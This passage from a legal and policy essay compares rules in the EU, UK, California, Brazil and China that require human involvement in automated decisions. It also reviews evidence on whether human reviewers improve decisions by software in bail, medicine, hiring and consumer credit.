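| GDPR, Article 22 | Software may not decide alone, with three exceptions | The organisation | Before the decision, or afterwards on request under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Software may decide alone, except with sensitive data | The person affected | After the decision, on request |
| California privacy rules | Software may decide alone unless the person opts out | The person affected | Before the decision, or afterwards if the business offers an appeal |
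| California SB 947 | Software may not fire or discipline anyone alone | The employer | Before the decision |
| *State v. Loomis* | A judge decides and may consider a score | The judge | Throughout |
| EU AI Act | Software may decide under human oversight | The system's builder and user | While the system runs, but not necessarily in each case |

### The UK's permission with safeguards

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Articles 22A to 22D to the UK GDPR. A UK lender can now let software refuse a loan without relying on any of Article 22's three exceptions. The lender still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, and must provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA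 world* calls the old approach "ban-with-exceptions" and the new one "allow-with-safeguards".

If software alone closes a driver's account for suspected fraud, a UK company breaks the law only if it fails to provide the safeguards. The company should give the driver information about the decision, but no human has to look at the case if the driver never objects.

The UK safeguards are wider than the EU's in one respect. Outside policing and the intelligence services, they apply to all significant decisions made by software alone, not only to those based on a contract or consent.

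The ban still applies to decisions that use special category data, such as health or ethnic origin. Software may make these decisions alone if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and must also serve a substantial public interest. A second ban applies to organisations that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground that lets them use data for purposes such as preventing crime without weighing those purposes against the person's interests.

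The safeguards depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22A requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the decision, but it doesn't list what a reviewer must do. The Secretary of State can define meaningful involvement further through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. A minister could decide that two minutes per file is too little, or that a quick approval is enough. Such a rule would prevent disputes like the one over Uber's team in Krakow, but the power also lets a government narrow the safeguards without a new Act.

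The same section of the Act contains two other standards for human involvement. Police forces can withhold the safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, so the suspect, unlike a refused borrower, gets a review without asking for one. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an analyst could step in but never did.

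The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, began consulting on draft guidance about automated decision-making on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the draft excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. This exclusion is hard to apply to credit, because people also wrote the Finnish points table in advance, yet it profiled applicants and determined whether they got a loan. For decisions that are serious only for some people, such as freezing a bank account, the draft encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can reliably tell who will be seriously affected.

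The ICO's (2026) draft impact assessment reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. *The Data Use and Access Bill* (delli Santi, 2025), a briefing from the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, had recommended extending the rights to partly automated decisions, which would have made this inconsistency matter less, but Parliament kept them limited to solely automated ones. The reform may still give companies less reason to fake human review. Under a ban, a company can make a forbidden practice look lawful by having an employee approve refusals unread, whereas in the UK this would only let the company avoid the safeguards.

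### Opting out or appealing in California

From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will apply to automated decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. A business will have to tell people before it uses the technology, and will normally have to let them opt out.

The business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and must consider any relevant information the person supplies. The business must also explain how to appeal. Because the business chooses which option to offer, a person who wants a decision made without software may have no way to get one.

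Appeals make better use of reviewers' time than opt-outs. Suppose software refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, 20 of them wrongly. If applicants chosen at random opt out, on average one in 50 would have been wrongly refused. If refused applicants chosen at random appeal instead, on average one in ten will have been wrongly refused. Applicants can also wait for the software's decision before choosing whether to appeal, whereas they must opt out before they know it.

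Opting out has the advantage that the employee who decides the case has no automated refusal to defer to. Reviewers on appeal have more mistakes among their files, but this helps nobody if they nearly always confirm the software's decisions.

The regulations also remove the opt-out for some uses at work and in education if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. For example, an employer can use this exception for software that assesses applicants' ability to do a job. The exception is close to the idea of replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a good one. But the business first judges whether its own tool is good enough, and an applicant is poorly placed to dispute that judgment.

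The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed broader rules. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that makes a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it, which would have included many scores that employees use as a key factor. The final definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the National Law Review explains, reviewers must be trained to interpret the output and must analyse it and other relevant information. A lender whose staff do this owes applicants neither an opt-out nor an appeal under these rules, so California has the same gap as Article 22.

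The California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to artificial intelligence from its rules. One commenter feared that companies would escape the rules by calling their algorithms AI. The agency disagreed, because the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making.

### Corroboration before a dismissal

California's SB 947 requires employers to involve a human before an automated decision takes effect, whether or not the worker asks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. That bill would also have required notices to job applicants, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. SB 947's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it the first such law in the United States in *Legislature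 Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

Under *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

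Someone hearing an appeal needs a reason to change the result, so an undecided reviewer will probably leave it alone. SB 947 reverses this default. An undecided reviewer has not corroborated the software's output, so it is set aside. Automation bias can still affect the reviewer.

The weakness is that the reviewer can corroborate an output with the same data that produced it, as well as with personnel files, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded two idle hours a day. The reviewer will find those hours in the scanner log even if the scanner was broken. Asking the packer would reveal the fault, but the law does not require anyone to hear her side first.

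A dismissed worker learns about the software from a separate written notice, which the employer must give her when it tells her of the dismissal. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It must also name a contact. She can ask for a description of her own data, but she has no right to a second decision.

If she complains to the state's Labor Commissioner and someone shows that an automated system was used to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put much the same burden on Uber. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but courts can also award punitive damages and order an employer to stop.

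Earlier drafts gave workers more protection. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages, leaving enforcement to the Commissioner and public prosecutors. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and deleted most references to deactivation. One reference remains in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. California generally treats app-based drivers as independent contractors, so these drivers, whose position is most like that of the Uber drivers in Europe, will probably get nothing from SB 947. The privacy regulations cover independent contractors and may help them more.

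Employers subject to those regulations must follow them as well as SB 947. Checking only the scanner log might satisfy SB 947 but not count as human involvement under the privacy rules. The packer could then be entitled to an opt-out or an appeal.

### When a judge uses a score

In *Loomis*, a judge made the decision, and the question was how much weight he could give to software. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the tool in the dispute over race and error rates, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these ratings when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

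Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose method was a trade secret, that the score described groups and not him, and that COMPAS wrongly took account of his gender. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected these arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could verify the answers and public records that went into the score, and that using gender made the predictions more accurate.

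But the court set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn judges about its weaknesses, including the secrecy of its method, its reliance on group data, and studies suggesting that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.

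The court did not say how to tell whether a score had been determinative. The sentencing judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. He may well have been right, since the charges and Loomis's record gave him other reasons. But a judge swayed by the score could sincerely say the same, and could nearly always cite other reasons.

In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on a pattern across many loan applications, which an outsider can check. A similar test for sentencing would compare the sentences of many defendants with similar records but different risk scores. A single defendant can't easily obtain that evidence, and *Loomis* doesn't require courts to collect it.

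*Loomis* also left open how much a defendant may learn about a secret method if the score did affect the sentence, and whether the same limits apply to other official decisions, such as cutting a welfare payment. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. The French law of 1978 was stricter because it completely barred judgments based on a profile.

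### Review, refusal and a hearing

Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing that affect their interests, and expressly mentions credit profiles. The version Congress passed in 2018 required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed those words before the law took effect, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt to restore them. A Brazilian lender can therefore argue that review by a second program satisfies the right. Such a review might be enough for an applicant with a false payment record if the program can check the receipt, but it would help very little if the program reruns the same model on the same data.

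China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives people a right to refuse decisions made only by automated means if they have a major impact on their rights and interests. This right is clearly an opt-out, unlike the ambiguous right in Article 22 of the GDPR. The same article of the Chinese law also protects people who don't opt out, by requiring automated decisions to be fair in their results and forbidding unreasonable differences in the prices offered to different customers.

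Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having their views taken into consideration". This wording emphasizes being heard. A lender would presumably need a human to consider the applicant's views, though the treaty does not expressly require it.

### The AI Act's duties of oversight

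The EU's AI Act concentrates on what it calls high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, and divides responsibility for them between providers, who build them, and deployers, who use them. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the main rule on human oversight, which requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

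The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Reviewers need nearly the same qualities for a review to be meaningful under the GDPR, but the oversight staff have a different job. Article 14 requires that they be able to override any output, without requiring them to look at each one or to reconsider a decision because the person affected asks.

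Suppose a lender's software handles 3,000 applications a week, and the employee who oversees it sees refusals jump from 20 to 35 per cent after an update. She stops the system, and hundreds of people avoid a wrongful refusal without having to complain. But she would not notice one applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment, because a single error barely changes the refusal rate. This kind of oversight works better than an individual right for faults that repeat across many cases, though it can't replace an applicant's chance to prove that she paid.

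For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

The duty concerning automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers, because the context in which people work also causes the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the lender decides how much time its employee has to review each file.

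The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a high-risk system a right to an explanation. It applies if a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so it can cover a loan refusal that an employee properly considered, which Article 22 does not cover.

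The right in Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Partly for this reason, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. That is fair for decisions made by software alone, where the GDPR already requires an explanation, but Article 86 could add a good deal for decisions in which a human took a real part.

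An applicant who receives the explanation cannot use the Act to demand a new decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that people use the explanation to complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. It also calls for guidelines that encourage companies to explain decisions unprompted and require them to give reasons if they refuse to explain one. A complaint might get a faulty system corrected, but the authority does not decide who should get a loan.

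### When the AI Act applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law, postponed much of this shortly before it was due to start. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

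The general starting date remained 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions apply from that day if they had not already started and the amending law did not postpone them. These include Article 86, the right to an explanation, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. Formally, people have had this right since August.

Article 86 will probably do little in practice before December 2027. It covers high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system on them has also been postponed, and without that notice few will know to ask for an explanation. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally,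 that exempts every credit scoring system in private use today.

The exemption has no end date for private companies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A bank could keep an old scoring system outside the Act as long as it does not significantly change the system's design. Banks regularly refit their models to new data, and the amending law does not make clear whether refitting alone counts as a significant change.

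## Whether human review makes decisions better

Even a reviewer with enough information, time and authority to change an automated decision can change it for the worse. Reviewers correct some of the software's errors but also overturn some of its correct decisions, so review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces errors only if

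e × c > (1 − e) × w.

Suppose a lender's software decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. An employee reviews every decision, corrects 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct decisions. She fixes 300 errors and adds 450, so the lender ends up with 1,150 errors instead of 1,000. The total rises because there are nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones, and she is only six times as likely to change a wrong one.

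Now suppose she reviews only 1,000 appeals, and the software was wrong in 40 per cent of them. With the same skills, she fixes 120 errors and adds 30. The formula rearranges to e > w/(c + w), so her reviews help if the software is wrong in more than about 14 per cent of the cases she sees.

Review on request can therefore help even when reviewing every decision would do harm. But these figures are illustrative, and the result depends on who appeals. Huq expects wealth and knowledge to predict appeals better than merit does. If so, appealed decisions might be hardly more likely to be wrong than others, and this employee would do harm there too. Even in the favourable case, 600 of the lender's 1,000 errors never reach her. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a lender usually loses more from a bad loan than from turning away a good customer.

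The more accurate the software is, the harder it is to justify reviewing every decision. If 2 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong and a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than about 0.6 per cent of the correct decisions.

An organisation can also choose which cases a reviewer sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to flag possible payment errors for review in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In the simulation, 80 per cent of the flags are real errors, and officials correct 80 per cent of those. If officials correct only 60 per cent, 17 jurisdictions can still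 reach the target by reviewing flagged cases alone. The number is the same if the AI's detection rate falls by the same amount instead. Adding ordinary review of other cases raises it to 24 or 25. The simulation assumes these rates, so experiments are needed to measure what real reviewers achieve.

### People, machines and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

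Both comparisons are correct, but they suit different questions. An official who wants help with her work can compare how she does with and without the software. Someone who asks for human review of an automated decision needs to know whether the reviewer will improve on the software. In experiments where the AI alone outperformed the human alone, the two together fell 0.54 short of the AI. Where the human was better, the two together beat both by 0.46.

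In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. The researchers used the same interface and pool of participants for both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is less than they would have scored by accepting all its answers. On birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

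Most of those experiments were done before language models were widely used. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of humans and AI again beat humans alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35, though only 171 of the results allow the second comparison. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. But the pattern matches the earlier one, even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

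A trial with doctors shows how much accuracy can be lost when a person makes the final decision. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, in which researchers gave some of 50 physicians, chosen at random, access to a language model. Those physicians had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

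The results behind these averages vary widely, and laboratory tasks may be a poor guide to real reviews. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for relying heavily on artificial tasks. Courts provide some of the best evidence from real decisions, because American judges have used risk scores for years.

### Judges who can overrule a score

A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and on what conditions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation but often overrode it. They defined misconduct as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

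Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate this from the outcomes of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look inaccurate merely for wanting to release more people.

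Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher, an increase of 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, whereas the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The two groups had similar years of experience, so experience alone would not have identified the better judges.

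A court experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, September 2025) reports interim results from 1,891 cases in which researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. When the judge did not see the score, the decision differed from its recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

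The score alone would have done worse, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have been rearrested. Llama 3, a language model, also did worse than the judge. It was an early model and had only the score's inputs, so a current model with the full case file might do better.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the machine or the judge is more accurate partly because they compare different things. In the counts Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2024, the Wisconsin score recommended cash bail in 36.5 per cent of the cases in which the judge did not see the score, while the judge imposed cash bail in 25 per cent. A harsher system demands bail unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. Angelova and her co-authors removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin result may therefore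 be as much a reason to change the score's threshold as to keep the judge.

Judges in Utah were harsher than the score recommended in a second experiment described in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), where they decided 9,855 cases from paper files without a hearing. They imposed cash bail against the score's recommendation to release in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they had not seen the score, and in 46.1 per cent when they had. Among defendants whose score the judges had not seen, 14.0 per cent of those given cash bail against the recommendation were rearrested, compared with 9.8 per cent of those whom both judge and score would release. The judges may have noticed real risks, but this difference can't show whether bail was the right response, because nobody knows what these defendants would have done without it.

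Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and risk scores and found that the scores have at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They also found little evidence about when overriding a score makes a decision better.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, lowers c because the reviewer accepts errors she would have avoided on her own.

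*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

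The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20 per cent of the wrong suggestions and spoiled about 20 per cent of the right ones, so according to the formula they would improve on the system only if it was wrong more than half the time. The very experienced group corrected about 46 per cent and spoiled about 18 per cent, so they would help if the system was wrong more than about 28 per cent of the time. Real systems should make far fewer mistakes than either threshold, although radiologists may be more careful at work than in an experiment.

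Language models can have a similar influence. In experiments reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people made a guess, saw a language model's guess and moved towards it, but were no more accurate overall. They moved less when the model was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its errors. Participants who also saw arguments did better when the model was wrong.

Showing reviewers more information does not reliably solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Participants given a detailed log of the steps missed small errors that had important effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so their confidence was a misleading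 measure of how well they were doing.

### Selective overriding

Reviewers can also reject good advice from the software. This is especially harmful when they follow the software only when it supports what they already prefer.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

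Some participants decided alone, while others received recommendations from either a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality or a "fair" one that ignored both. Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants who worked alone tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and shifted participants' choices against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI, so a fair recommendation neither removed nor worsened their biases.

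Participants often departed from the AI's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. But they did not use this independence to resist discrimination, and EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent it.

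How closely people follow a biased system varies greatly. *BiasLab* (2026) mentions a hiring experiment in which people chose the candidates a racially biased AI favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates.

Judges also override recommendations selectively. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by Ho on judges who received sentencing recommendations from software. When it recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges declined to offer an alternative to jail more often if the defendant was Black. Black defendants received jail terms about a month longer on average than similar white defendants. Human discretion allowed this unequal treatment, and a rule that only guaranteed a human decision would not have prevented it.

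### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even if reviewers never overturn a correct decision. In his view, most evidence suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors or biases, but a rule that assumes they can makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. A welfare agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a caseworker approves every result, and the vendor can say that the software only gives advice. Both then face less pressure to fix it.

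Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and that the public should have a say. An article in The Parliament Magazine similarly proposed that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight. The article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

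In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When something goes wrong, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An employee who has two minutes to review each loan file is in this position. If she approves a discriminatory refusal, the lender that chose the model and set her workload can treat it as her mistake.

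But advice from software can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some bail cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Judges may have feared mistakes less when they could point to a recommendation. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, adds that the recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying risk predictions stayed the same, so judges were not simply responding to new information about risk.

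Public pressure can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates barely changed.

If reviewers can be blamed for overriding the software but not for agreeing with it, they have a reason to leave its errors uncorrected. An organisation that wants corrections therefore has to protect reviewers who make reasonable ones that turn out badly, and accept responsibility for the errors they could not have caught.

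### When people catch what the software misses

Green's conclusion is too general for some of the evidence. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child mistreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the scoring tool display the wrong score for some reports, so the researchers could see how staff reacted to unplanned errors.

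Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises another finding, that after the county introduced the tool, more of the reports staff chose to investigate led to services for the family. Other changes over the same period may have contributed, because the finding compares results before and after the tool was introduced.

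Hotline staff could catch these errors because they heard the caller's account and could look at records themselves, so they noticed when a score did not fit the facts. The best bail judges also made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, participants saw only six characteristics of each applicant and could not find out more. The generic AI used all six, and the fair AI used all but gender and nationality.

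Extra information helps only if reviewers know which facts matter. The weaker bail judges had extra information too, but used it badly. Most reviewers get little help learning what matters. Participants in the Commission's study complained that they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Some tasks are also easier to check than others. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who review requests for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond to a claim. The reviewers had to check whether documents met specific requirements, and the assistant cited the passages it relied on, so reviewers could look them up immediately. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points across 204 paired cases, and reviews took less time. Someone reviewing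 a loan decision cannot look up whether the borrower will default next year.

This suggests having software make the forecast and people check the facts behind it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that combinations did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. A reviewer of loan refusals could, for example, be allowed to correct a false payment record but not to replace the model's estimate of risk with her own. She would correct fewer kinds of error but also spoil fewer good decisions. This would disadvantage applicants with unusual circumstances that the model can't represent.

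Neither the bail studies nor the Commission's experiment tested a review requested by the person affected, which is what Article 22 provides after certain automated decisions. An applicant who sends a receipt gives the reviewer evidence that the software never had, so c could be much higher than in these experiments, though how much higher is unknown. An organisation could measure it by mixing cases with known answers, some decided correctly and some not, into its reviewers' ordinary work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using cases known to have been decided wrongly to train overseers. Adding correctly decided cases and using both kinds as a regular test would show how many errors each reviewer corrects and how many correct decisions each one wrongly changes.

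## Credit and other retail finance

The right to a human decision has the most practical force in finance, especially in consumer lending. Software decides many loan applications, a refusal can have serious consequences, and the applicant often has the evidence to correct a mistake. Under separate credit legislation, EU lenders have had to offer human review of automated credit assessments since 20 November 2026, even if an employee made the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR does not require a review in that case.

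### What a refused borrower can ask for

The new rules are in Article 18 of the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225*. Suppose the woman whose file wrongly shows a missed payment applies for her 5,000-euro loan under these rules.

The lender must first assess thoroughly, and in the consumer's interest, whether she can repay. It needs relevant and accurate information about her income and expenses, and must verify it where necessary. It may not use information from social networks or special category data, such as data about her health, and it may not base the assessment only on her credit history. Svea Ekonomi, which never asked the Finnish applicant what he earned, would not have met this standard.

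If a lender's assessment of a credit applicant involves automated processing of her personal data, she can demand human intervention. She is then entitled to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her point of view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result.

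Because Article 18 uses the word "involves", a borrower keeps the right to a review whether an employee read her file for an hour or not at all. In the Amsterdam case, by contrast, the fourth Uber driver's claim under Article 22 was weakened because a human had taken part. The borrower does not have to prove what happened inside the bank, and the bank cannot avoid a review by adding an employee for show.

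The lender must give the explanation, even if a credit agency calculated the score. A bank that buys scores will therefore need enough information from the agency to explain them. The bank in the SCHUFA case did not have that information.

Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not say how much time or authority the reviewer needs. In *Los derechos del consumidor*, the legal scholar Guillem Izquierdo thinks these safeguards may do little for consumers.

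The reviewer also has less freedom than the phrase "human intervention" suggests, because a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. The woman's receipt can change that assessment. If she had really missed the payment because she was in hospital, her explanation would help only if it made repayment look more likely, and the reviewer could not approve the loan out of sympathy.

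Once the lender has signed the contract, it cannot cancel the loan or worsen the terms on the grounds that it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. This protects borrowers but may make reviewers cautious, since a bad loan costs the lender more than a lost customer does.

### How Germany applies the directive

The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) implements the directive in Germany. A lender must tell the borrower about her right to human intervention once the automated processing is complete. If it refuses her because of information from a credit agency, it must also tell her what the agency reported and which categories of data it took into account. The woman would then probably discover the false entry before she asked anyone to review it.

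The right covers many "buy now, pay later" purchases, which earlier consumer credit law did not. It does not cover a shop that gives its own customers time to pay, without charge and without another company providing the credit. Large online sellers can use this exemption only if they demand payment within 14 days of delivery. The right does not cover home loans either. A bank that refuses a mortgage after an automated assessment must disclose that the assessment was automated, but the new German provision does not entitle the applicant to a human review.

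A borrower whom the software accepts at a high interest rate also has weaker rights. The lender must tell her if it used automated processing of her data to personalise the offer. But her right to a review covers the assessment of her creditworthiness and the decision to grant credit, and does not expressly include the price.

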